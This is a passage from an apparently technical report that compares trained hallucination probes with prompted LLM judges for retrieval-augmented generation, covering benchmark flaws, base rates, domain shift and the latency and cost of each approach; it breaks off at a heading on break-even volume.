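Source length explains a misplaced threshold better than it explains why word overlap and the size of the feed-forward output reversed direction on LLM-AggreFact with all seven extractors. If longer sources lowered every claim's overlap in the same proportion, the claims would stay in the same order and the direction would not reverse, so something else must differ too. For example, LLM-AggreFact combines ten sub-tasks in this test, and sources could be longer in those where most claims are supported. Singh and colleagues expect the gap to shrink to between one and three points if they raise the limit to 2,000 characters and add two more datasets of claims. They had not yet tried this, and because it changes two things at once, it would not show whether length was the cause.

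Chen and colleagues measured the effect of length more directly. They split the TRIVIA+ test answers by the number of characters in the source. The table gives F1 for each group.

| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hand-refined prompt | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same with three solved examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| The same with an automatically optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
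| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on TRIVIA+ | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

The detectors performed almost equally on short sources but very differently on long ones. The fine-tuned model's performance fell the most, although its training data included long sources. Mistral-7B is much smaller and older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may handle long texts poorly however it is trained.

No comparable breakdown by length exists for extractors. The longest RAGTruth test input fills only about two thirds of the Grounding Probe's 4,096-token limit. Volodichev and colleagues ran their extractors on complete TRIVIA+ sources and got good results overall, but they also trained on TRIVIA+ and did not separate the scores by length. Detectors that use attention features can also be unable to process long sources. When Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP, which tracks how much a generator copies from its source, it could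 not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the sources were too long.

### New domains

HaluBench draws on six sources, so researchers can fit a detector in one domain and test it in another. Volodichev and colleagues did this with five published attention detectors, using Qwen3-8B as the extractor. The table shows AUROCs for three of them. Lookback Lens appears twice, first fitted on the domain it was tested on and then on the other five. INTRYGUE, which combines entropy with attention signals from induction heads, was fitted on the other five. RAUQ needs no fitting.

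| Test domain | Lookback Lens, same domain | Lookback Lens, other five | INTRYGUE, other five | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| CovidQA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| PubMedQA | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| FinanceBench | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

When fitted on a single domain, Lookback Lens had an average AUROC of 0.51 on the other five, 0.15 lower than on the domain it was fitted on. INTRYGUE's AUROC dropped by only about 0.01. But INTRYGUE still did worse than chance on DROP, scoring 0.38 to 0.41 whichever domain it was fitted on, because the relationship between its score and hallucination is reversed there.

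No method exceeded 0.53 on FinanceBench, including those fitted on FinanceBench itself. The detectors therefore failed on financial filings even when they did not have to transfer from other text. An organisation that checks financial answers cannot assume that labelling its own data will make an attention detector work.

The test is weaker evidence about trained probes than it may seem. The Lookback Lens variant averaged the ratios of at most ten heads, whereas Chuang and colleagues had trained a classifier on every head and found that a high ratio suggested hallucination for some heads and the opposite for others. A plain average cannot use such heads properly, which may be why the variant's AUROC fell well below 0.5 in places, including 0.31 on RAGTruth after fitting on CovidQA. The experiment also left out trained probes on hidden states and on sink scores from every head, both of which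 had done far better on HaluBench as a whole than features from a few selected heads. Each domain had only 138 to 166 test answers, so a typical AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.09.

Public data may still help if a team adds some of its own. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, used customer-service conversations from four large brands and trained small encoders that outperformed existing methods. They found it useful to combine a little in-domain data with public datasets. Their conversations also contained text that the benchmarks mostly lack, such as small talk and questions, which no source could support or contradict. Artificial training data is riskier. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, could only partly confirm earlier findings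 about truthfulness in hidden states, and found that generalising to realistic model-written answers was still difficult.

### New languages

Rathmayr and colleagues tested only English. The closest evidence on other languages is Tanveer Singh's *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which tests Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Singh replaced about 40% of the content words in Hindi questions and passages with English words, then had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer the questions. On Hinglish, probes on each model's own hidden states had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939 when trained only on English and 0.939 to 0.991 when trained on Hindi.

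The English probes scored higher on Hinglish than on English, where their best scores ranged from about 0.76 to 0.89. A detector should not improve on an unfamiliar language, so the Hinglish answers were probably easier to classify, possibly because of how they were labeled. Software labeled an answer as hallucinated if it shared too few words with a reference answer, and by that rule Mistral-7B hallucinated in more than 99% of its Hindi and Hinglish answers. A rate that high suggests that the labels partly measured wording or choice of language. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers were labeled faithful, which left very few to test on.

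An organisation that works in another language should therefore test an English probe on human-labelled text in that language before relying on it. The test set can be small at first, since a few examples would be enough to reveal a drop to chance-level performance.

### New base rates

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones. If *p* is the base rate, the share of its flags that are correct is

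precision = 0.8*p* / [0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)]

If 35% of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the detector flags 280 hallucinated answers and 130 supported ones, for a precision of 68%. At 9.3%, GPT-4's hallucination rate in the RAGTruth test set, it flags 74 hallucinated answers and 181 supported ones. Precision drops to 29%, even though the detector still catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones.

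Base rates vary this much within RAGTruth. The next table shows the same hypothetical detector at the base rates that Dubanowska and colleagues list for two RAGTruth generators.

| Answers | Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, data-to-text | 95% | 99% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4, data-to-text | 28% | 61% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, summaries | 8% | 25% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, questions | 4% | 15% | 0.25 |

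The Grounding Probe shows the same effect on real answers. Its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.763 on the full test set but only 0.404 to 0.405 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated about 10% of the time. The hypothetical detector's F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.43 when the base rate drops from 35% to 9.3%, so the base rate alone could account for most of the probe's fall. The rest is probably because these answers are harder to classify, since the probe also ranked them less well than the full set. Averaging the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect raised F1 on these answers to between 0.563 and 0.579, still far below 0.763.

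Raising the threshold can recover some precision. Rathmayr and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in training, so a score *s* should work roughly as a probability for a set in which half the answers are hallucinated. For another base rate *p*, the odds that an answer is hallucinated are

odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.093, a score of 0.8 gives odds of 4 × 0.103 = 0.41, or a probability of 29%. An answer is more likely hallucinated than not only if its score is above about 0.91. The formula assumes that the original scores were well calibrated and that hallucinated and supported answers each look much as they did in training. A new task or domain can break the second assumption, so it is safer to choose a threshold using a random sample of the organisation's own answers.

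A team without such a sample can fix the number of flags instead. If reviewers have time for 5% of answers, the team can set the threshold at the score that the top 5% of recent answers exceed. This requires no labels, and the team can then estimate precision from the reviewers' verdicts. If 29 of the first 100 flags are correct, the true precision is probably between 20% and 38%. To estimate how many hallucinations the detector missed, reviewers also need to check a sample of unflagged answers.

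### Do prompted judges hold up better?

A prompted judge has no labelled training set to overfit, so its performance should drop less when the task or domain changes. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with the same prompt on four datasets. Their published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to calculate the base rate and balanced accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Base rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
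|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 50% | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Dolly | 43% | 0.651 | 0.692 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.694 | 0.766 |
| RAGTruth questions | 18% | 0.617 | 0.825 |

The judge scored well above chance on every dataset. Its F1 was lowest on RAGTruth, even though its balanced accuracy was highest there, because hallucinations are rarest in that dataset. Low base rates reduce a judge's precision just as they reduce a probe's. On RAGTruth, the judge caught 86% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 21% of supported ones, so at a base rate of 9.3% its precision would be about 30%.

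The results on long sources also favour the judge, and they suggest that fitting a method to examples makes it less robust on longer sources. From the shortest sources to the longest, F1 fell by 0.09 with the hand-refined prompt, 0.12 with added examples, 0.17 with the optimised prompt and 0.22 with fine-tuning. But SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model for several answers and checks whether they agree, is not trained on labels and its F1 still fell by 0.19 to 0.23, so avoiding training data is not enough to make a method robust.

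A weak LLM judge can fail on a new dataset as badly as a probe can. Volodichev and colleagues kept each judge's prompt the same across three benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B had AUROCs of 0.786 to 0.909, but Phi-4-mini scored 0.771 on HaluBench and only 0.550 on RAGTruth questions, which is close to guessing.

None of this evidence compares probes and judges on the same shift to new text. Volodichev and colleagues retrained their extractors for each benchmark, and Chen and colleagues list training on one benchmark and testing on another as future work. A direct comparison would train a probe on RAGTruth, choose a judge's prompt using the same answers, and then run both on TRIVIA+ without further changes. On present evidence, a strong judge is the safer choice for an unfamiliar task or kind of document. A probe would first have to be tested on newly labelled answers from that task or kind of document,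 and may need retraining on them.

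## Can the benchmarks settle the comparison?

The benchmarks cannot yet settle the comparison, because several of their flaws affect the results by more than the gaps between the two methods. Most of the known flaws, including missing human labels, surface cues and untuned judge prompts, favour a detector trained on the benchmark over a prompted judge. Labels written by a language model instead favour a judge from the same model family.

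### What did RAGTruth's annotators miss?

Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields. Two annotators read each answer, and they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. If each independently made mistakes at a rate *e*, they would disagree on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the answers, so the observed 8.2% disagreement implies an *e* of about 4%. The true error rate could be higher, because two annotators also agree when both overlook the same invented detail.

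Later checks suggest that this happened often. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a re-annotation of 408 test answers, called RAGTruth++, that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. They also built a larger set, RAGTruth-Enhance, by using a language model to check 2,675 test answers. The model's labels differed from the original ones on 1,546 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals. If each case is one answer, the share of hallucinated answers rises from about 35% to about 59%.

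Omissions like these favour trained detectors. Suppose 590 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated but the annotators marked only 350 of them. A perfect judge would flag all 590, but the benchmark would count 240 of those flags as false alarms, giving the judge an F1 of 0.74. A trained detector that reproduced the annotators' labels exactly would have an F1 of 1, even though it missed 41% of the hallucinated answers.

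LettuceDetect, which was trained on the original RAGTruth labels, easily beat GPT-4-turbo when scored against the original labels. On the RAGTruth++ labels, it caught only 23% of the hallucinated answers and had an F1 of 0.371, while GPT-4o mini, given a single direct prompt, caught 63% and had an F1 of 0.727.

F1 probably exaggerates this reversal, though. The new labels average more than two marked spans per answer, so most of the 408 answers probably contain hallucinations. If more than 57% do, flagging every answer would give a higher F1 than GPT-4o mini's. LettuceDetect may still rank the answers well but have a threshold suited to the old labels.

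The RAGTruth-Enhance labels may also favour language-model judges, because a language model chose which answers to review. If the model made the same mistake as an annotator, nobody corrected the label. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the answers on which the model and the annotators agreed and found over 98% of the labels correct. With so few checks, the true error rate could still be several percent.

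Other judges disagree with the original labels even more. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three judges reviewed 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. The Qwen judge labelled 74.4% of them hallucinated, the Llama judge 78.4% and the Gemma judge 97.7%. The paper does not establish whether the judges or the annotators were right. A judge that flags nearly every answer is of little use for checking labels, so the Gemma result in particular is weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

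*100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2024) also reports wrong annotations and defective sources, such as a passage on reheating chicken that jumps from step 1 to step 4. Missing steps do not make a label wrong, because a detector can still compare the answer with the remaining text. There is also a conflict of interest in reporting errors, since the paper uses RAGTruth to evaluate its own system.

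We have not yet found a test that scores an extractor on the new labels. Running one would take little work, because Rathmayr and colleagues have published the Grounding Probe's prediction for every test answer.

### Labelling rules that a judge never sees

Even careful annotators need a rule for borderline cases. In one example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article never gives his job title. Annotators had to label this "not mentioned", even if they knew it was true. But they could accept that a company "handles fulfillment logistics" if the article said it would pick, pack and ship products. Remarks about the answer itself, such as a note that it reflects the writer's understanding of the article, did not count as hallucinations.

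A trained detector can learn such rules from the labels, while a judge has to guess them unless its prompt states them. Adding the annotators' guidelines to the judge's prompt would fix this. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they told their judge to accept reasonable inferences and remarks that make no specific factual claim. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that the same convention governs their training and test labels, so a good test score alone cannot show that the probe detects missing support and hasn't just learned the convention.

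### Labels written by GPT-4

In the comparison by Belikova and colleagues, GPT-4 labeled two of the three datasets, EManual and ExpertQA. To produce these labels, Friel and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo reason step by step and judge both the whole answer and each sentence in it. They repeated the annotation up to three times when the two levels contradicted each other, which left conflicts in under 2% of the data. Repeating the annotation doesn't remove mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently.

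GPT-4o may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4 made in labeling the data, and these would then be scored as correct. The extractors' classifiers can also learn those mistakes, but only from their training labels, of which there are at most 1,000. GPT-4's labels may therefore raise both methods' scores, but they probably raise GPT-4o's more.

The published scores are not enough to confirm this. GPT-4o inside RAGAS had a large lead over the best extractor recipe on EManual but none on ExpertQA, and the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the labels. Human labels for a few hundred EManual answers would help test it.

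Chen and colleagues tested a judge on labels from its own model, which is a more extreme case. The judge led the fine-tuned Mistral-7B by 0.029 in F1 on human labels but by 0.221 on its own model's labels. Mistral had trained on human labels, so training it on labels from the judge's model might have narrowed that gap.

Random errors in the labels can also reverse a small lead. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human test labels at random, the judge without solved examples fell from 0.694 to 0.609, while the fine-tuned Mistral fell from 0.663 to 0.620 and moved ahead.

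### Can a detector succeed without the source?

A trained detector can score well by recognising how hallucinated answers tend to look. Volodichev and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used only the words of each answer, giving more weight to words that are rare in other answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.842 on the original HaluBench without access to any source.

Much of the problem came from HaluEval, which supplies 10,000 of HaluBench's answers. Its supported answers are mostly short names, while its hallucinated ones are mostly long sentences. The researchers kept only 1,108 of these answers, with equal numbers of hallucinated and supported ones at every length. The word classifier's AUROC then fell to 0.663. All their HaluBench results for extractors and judges use this filtered version. Scores on the original version are much weaker evidence of whether a detector can check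 an answer against its source.

Results from Chen and colleagues show how much such cues can help a trained model. The table gives F1 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and for Mistral-7B fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Dataset | How the hallucinations arose | Judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | ChatGPT wrote them on request | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth questions | in ordinary answers | 0.617 | 0.671 |
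| TRIVIA+ | in ordinary answers | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on hallucinations written to order, but its lead shrank on RAGTruth and disappeared on TRIVIA+.

Surface cues are weaker in ordinary answers but still present. The word classifier reached 0.726 on RAGTruth questions and 0.658 on TRIVIA+. Length alone reached 0.664 over all RAGTruth tasks, though it explains little of the Grounding Probe's performance. Rathmayr and colleagues did not isolate other cues. Villuri and colleagues add that labels produced by simple rules can create a false signal for probes that persists when the probes are applied to new data.

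### Why does mixing generators raise the score?

The combination of the Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect has an AUROC of 0.924 when all RAGTruth test answers are pooled, but 0.896 when AUROC is calculated for each generator and then averaged. Pooling can raise the AUROC because a detector can beat chance by recognising which generator wrote an answer and giving every answer from the weak generator a higher score, without checking whether the answer is supported.

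| Generator | Hallucinated answers | Supported answers | Score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The detector gives all answers from the same generator the same score, so its AUROC within each generator is 0.5. Pooled across generators, the five hallucinated and five supported answers make 25 pairs. The detector ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong. Counting each tie as half, its pooled AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80.

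RAGTruth's six generators hallucinated in 9.3% to 55.8% of their test answers. Given these rates, a detector that scored each answer only by which generator wrote it would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the full test set. That is higher than the scores of three of the four small models that Rathmayr and colleagues prompted as judges.

Pooling the generators raised the trained detectors' scores by similar amounts. When scores are averaged by generator instead, the probe on its own drops from 0.894 to 0.857 and LettuceDetect-large drops from 0.864 to 0.826, so their order stays the same. Pooling could also raise a prompted judge's score if the judge tends to flag the writing style of weak generators, but a trained detector can learn each generator's style from its labels. The separate scores are more relevant to an organisation that uses one generator, because it will never benefit from pooling.

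### Choices made on the test answers

Choosing settings by their test scores favours the method with more settings to try, usually the trained detector. Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they scored about 944 configurations on the same test set. To estimate how much this inflated their results, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations of extractor and weight on one random half of the answers and tested it on the other half. Choosing this way inflated the score by only 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1.

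A small test set makes it more likely that a method will rank first by chance, though it does not by itself favour small-model detectors or LLM judges. Volodichev and colleagues had 160 hallucinated test answers for RAGTruth questions. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.87 at about ±0.04, and the true interval is wider because several answers share each question. If someone tested 16 equally good recipes with independent errors of that size, the best would look about 0.03 better than it was. Recipes tested on the same answers share many errors, which reduces the effect, but 0.03 is as large as several of the leads in the published comparisons.

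Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned Mistral's threshold to maximise F1 on the test answers, while their judges gave only verdicts, so had no threshold to adjust. This favoured Mistral, so the judge's lead on TRIVIA+ is more convincing than it looks from the scores alone.

### Untuned prompts and familiar test data

Giving the judge a single untuned prompt favours the extractor, because only the extractor's classifier is fitted to the labels. The best prompt also varies by model. When Volodichev and colleagues chose among four templates for each of their nine judges, Qwen3.5-9B did best with strict rules and eight solved examples, Gemma-4-E4B with a short definition of hallucination, and Phi-4-mini with a question about unsupported claims. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single template, which may have suited some of their models much better than others.

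RAGTruth is also older than all four of the Grounding Probe's extractors and the newest judges, so any of these models may have seen its answers, or even its labels, during training. This could help either method, but it matters most for recent judges because a judge can use a memorised label directly. Between 2024 and 2026, open judges improved most on RAGTruth, the oldest benchmark, and least on TRIVIA+, the newest. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but TRIVIA+ also has much longer sources, so the pattern does not prove that the newer judges memorised anything.

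### What should a benchmark contain?

Chen and colleagues propose seven requirements for a benchmark of hallucination detectors:

1. The hallucinations occur in ordinary answers, not in text written to contain them.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The tasks involve long sources, as many RAG systems do.
4. The training labels include versions with realistic errors, since few organisations can afford clean ones.
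5. The answers include both contradictions of the source and additions to it.
6. Several generators wrote the answers.
7. The answers cover several domains.

None of the 23 existing benchmarks the researchers reviewed meets all seven requirements. RAGTruth lacks only the imperfect training labels, but its sources are much shorter than those of TRIVIA+, which they built to meet all seven. The requirements do not cover whether the models could have trained on the benchmark or how well a classifier does without seeing the source, both problems described above.

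TRIVIA+ covers only question answering, and its generators are Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing questions by low word overlap with a reference answer may have left out subtle errors. But detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap, so the selection does not seem to have made detection much easier.

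The winner on TRIVIA+ depends on the measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than the best extractor on F1. The extractor led on AUROC, 0.824 to 0.766, but Claude's figure came from yes-or-no verdicts rather than graded scores. Claude flagged 82% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 71% of the supported ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for GPT-4o, graded scores consistent with those rates would give Claude an AUROC of about 0.85, which is higher than the extractor's.

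ReDeEP, which uses the internal values of Llama-2 models, did much worse. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its F1 fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+, where flagging every answer would score about 0.52. This is evidence against ReDeEP but not against extractors in general, since the Qwen3 extractors did far better on TRIVIA+.

### A fair test

A convincing comparison would need new data and equal preparation for both methods:

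1. Collect answers from several current generators, using documents that the models cannot have seen in training. Set aside one domain, such as insurance policies, and use it only for testing.
2. Have two people label every sentence under written guidelines, without seeing any detector's output. A third person settles disagreements.
3. Give both methods the same 500 or so development answers. Use them to train the probe and choose its layer, and to choose the judge's prompt, solved examples and threshold. Include the labelling guidelines in the judge's prompt.
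4. Use a current, full-size proprietary model as the judge. Test it once with a single verdict per answer and once with reasoning about each statement, and ask for a graded score both times.
5. Fix every setting, then score the same test answers with both methods. Report AUROC and F1 separately for each generator and domain, with an interval for the difference between the methods.
6. Recheck the labels wherever either method disagrees with them, along with a random sample of the rest. The reviewers should not know which method disagreed.

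Two controls would show whether the detectors use the source. One is a classifier given only the answer, and it should do much worse than both methods. The other pairs some answers with sources from unrelated questions. Almost all of these answers should then count as unsupported, so a detector whose scores hardly change is relying on something other than the source.

A test set of about 2,000 answers, 400 of them hallucinated, would give an AUROC of 0.87 a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.02. The interval for the difference between the two methods' AUROCs would be about the same if their errors are moderately correlated, so the test could detect a lead of 0.03. If two annotators each labeled every answer, at four minutes per answer, the work would take about 270 hours in total and cost roughly $6,700 at the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid. An equally precise result for the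 unseen domain would require a similar number of answers from that domain.

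## What do the two approaches cost, and how fast are they?

An extractor checks an answer in roughly 0.06 to 0.2 seconds on a data-centre GPU, while most current proprietary judges take between half a second and six seconds. A million checks cost about $60 in GPU time with an extractor, compared with $84 to $32,000 in fees with a proprietary judge. But idle hardware and staff time add much more to the cost of running an extractor locally than the checks themselves, so it saves money only at high volume and may never save money compared with the cheapest proprietary models.

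### Where the time goes

An extractor processes all the tokens in parallel in a single forward pass. The pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling the model's size or the text's length roughly doubles the computation. In the Grounding Probe, the classifier then adds less than half a millisecond.

A judge reads the text the same way but then writes its reply one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a 400-token explanation takes 4 seconds, and hidden reasoning takes just as long per token. The request also has to travel to the provider and may wait in a queue. RAGAS needs two consecutive calls.

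Rathmayr and colleagues timed their detectors on an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. These are averages over the RAGTruth test answers:

| Detector | Time per answer |
|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 3B | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 7B | 119 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 120 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 198 ms |

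Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's requires running both. Running LettuceDetect-large and the extractor one after the other on a single GPU takes 141 ms in total with the 3-billion-parameter extractor and 279 ms with the 14-billion-parameter one. On two GPUs, running both should take only as long as the slower detector, but in a test on one machine it took a third longer.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) timed proprietary judges on 120 items in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. A third of the items were HaluEval answers with their evidence. Each judge returned a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, and most of the reasoning models ran at low effort.

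| Judge | Median time | Fee per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.15 s | $0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.55 s | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 s | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 s | $6.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.89 s | $12.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.28 s | $5.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.14 s | $5.04 |

JEV is a hosted model that returns a probability for each allowed label and generates no text. Its 0.15-second response time includes network time, so the network accounts for little of the other judges' delay. Most of that delay probably comes from generating reasoning and answers. A hosted judge can therefore be nearly as fast as a local extractor if it also produces its result without generating text.

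Slow replies also matter when a user is waiting, and one in twenty GPT-6 Astra calls took longer than 3.86 seconds. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), Google's newer Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds per call and the smaller flash-lite 0.9 seconds, though both were reviewing security alerts rather than answers.

### When attention features slow the extractor down

Extracting attention statistics slows a forward pass only slightly on long inputs but a lot on short ones. When Volodichev and colleagues extracted them from every head of Qwen3-8B on an H100, a newer and faster GPU, the pass took 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. Below about 600 tokens, extraction added a fixed 60 ms. On five inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, the pass took 108 ms instead of 33 ms, but the GPU was busy for only 18 ms of that time. For most of the rest, it was waiting for Python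 code.

Many RAG checks are this short. The median input in the researchers' timing data from RAGTruth questions had about 500 tokens. The fixed delay also reduces the benefit of choosing a very small extractor. With Qwen3-0.6B, computing the statistics added about 170% to the processing time at 2,000 tokens, though the whole pass still took less than 100 ms.

Checking several answers in one batch spreads the fixed delay across them. In a test of single layers on short inputs, one input took 1.26 ms and a batch of eight took 4.71 ms, so batching cut the time per input by about half. Better code could also remove much of the delay, since very little of it is GPU work.

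### How much memory does an extractor need?

At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes for its weights, one with 8 billion needs 16, and one with 14 billion needs 28. LettuceDetect-large needs less than 1 gigabyte.

In tests by Volodichev and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used about 105 kilobytes of memory per token of text on top of its weights, which comes to 0.2 gigabytes at 2,000 tokens and 3.7 gigabytes at 35,000. An 8-billion-parameter extractor should therefore fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A 14-billion-parameter extractor needs a larger card, such as the 40-gigabyte A100 that Rathmayr and colleagues used. The fitted probe is a file of 4 to 11 megabytes.

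### The price of a million checks

Suppose an organisation runs a million checks a month, each with 2,000 tokens of instructions, source, question and answer. At 119 ms per check, a 7-billion-parameter extractor needs 33 GPU-hours a month.

That is probably too low, because 119 ms is an average over RAGTruth inputs, most of which are shorter than 2,000 tokens. A 2,000-token check takes about 28 trillion operations, which would need 90 ms even at the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion per second. At half the peak rate, which is more realistic, a check takes 180 ms and a million checks take 50 hours.

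GPU rental prices vary widely. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes $1.25 per A100-hour in its cost estimate. At that rate, 33 hours cost $41 and 50 hours cost $62. At twice the rate, 50 hours cost $125.

The probe on Qwen2.5 7B uses the output of the 17th of 28 layers, so the extractor could stop there and skip nearly 40% of the computation. The published times appear to include all 28 layers.

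A judge reads two billion tokens for the same million checks, and providers charge more per output token than per input token. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing* listed identical rates for comparable models. The most expensive pair in the table below costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the middle pair costs $2 and $10. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each cost $0.10 and $0.50.

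| Judge | 10 tokens written per check | 400 tokens written per check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $16,400 | $32,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $4,100 | $8,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $205 | $400 |

The first column is for a judge that returns only a verdict. The second is closer to one that also explains its verdict, since *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives about 400 written tokens as typical for checking a RAG answer. Hidden reasoning also counts as written tokens, so a reasoning model that returns one word can still cost much more than the first column shows.

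The most expensive proprietary judges cost about 80 times as much as the cheapest. None of the direct comparisons with extractors include Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, so anyone considering them for their low price would need to test their accuracy first.

JEV would cost even less. When Li, Miao and colleagues ran their tests, its price was $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that price, the million checks would cost $84, close to the cost of the GPU time alone. JEV judged 87.3% of 3,000 HaluEval answers correctly, compared with 88.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but it may do worse on ordinary RAG answers.

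These sums may still be too low. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the bill for DeepSeek, another judge, was $0.84 per 1,000 judgments, a third more than the researchers' software had estimated for the same requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 10% extra on recent models to keep processing in a chosen region, such as the United States.

### Discounts for waiting and for repetition

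Providers charge less when results can wait. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a 50% discount for batch jobs, which return results within 24 hours. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. These discounts suit an overnight audit, but not a check that must finish before a user sees the answer.

*Caching* reduces the price of text that appears at the start of many prompts, because the provider stores its processed form and reuses it. Cached tokens cost $0.20 per million instead of $8 with Claude Fable 5.2, and $0.10 instead of $2 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than processing it normally, so caching saves money after one reuse but wastes money if the text is never reused.

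In ordinary RAG, the passages change with each question, so usually only the instructions repeat. Caching saves the most when the repeated part of the prompt is long. Solved examples, for instance, improved most of the judges that Seo and colleagues tested. Adding 4,000 tokens of them to each prompt would raise the price of a million checks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 by $8,000 without caching and by about $400 with it.

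Caching also lowers the cost when many questions concern the same document. If 1,500 of each prompt's 2,000 tokens are a manual page that stays in the cache, the input for a million checks costs about $1,150 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of $4,000. A local extractor can also save computation by reusing the document's hidden states.

### What the GPU-hours leave out

A live service has to keep its GPU running between requests. Renting one for a month (730 hours) costs $912 at $1.25 an hour, although a million checks would keep it busy for only 7% of that time. A spare GPU, in case the first fails, would add another $912.

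Fitting a probe costs almost nothing by comparison. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes of A100 time per extractor, which costs about a dollar. Labels cost more. A team that labels 1,000 answers a year at four minutes each and pays $25 an hour would spend about $1,670, or $140 a month.

Engineering is likely to be the largest cost. An engineer has to deploy the model, monitor it and refit the probe when the documents change. If this takes a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $15,000 a month, it adds $3,000 a month. A judge also needs some maintenance and test labels, so these amounts should include only the extra work that the local detector requires.

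Weng and colleagues' experience at PayPal shows why a large percentage saving can still be a small sum. They sorted records of AI coding sessions with a proprietary judge, which cost $6.30 and took about half an hour per 1,000 sessions. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model on their own hardware did the same work for about $0.06 in three minutes. For all 148,000 sessions, that reduces the price from roughly $1,000 to $9. A saving of 99% sounds dramatic, but $1,000 would pay for only a day or two of the hypothetical engineer's time, so PayPal would have to repeat the job often to recover the cost of building the model. (Cost was not the only reason for the change, since the data also had to stay inside the company.)

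### At what volume does the local detector become cheaper?

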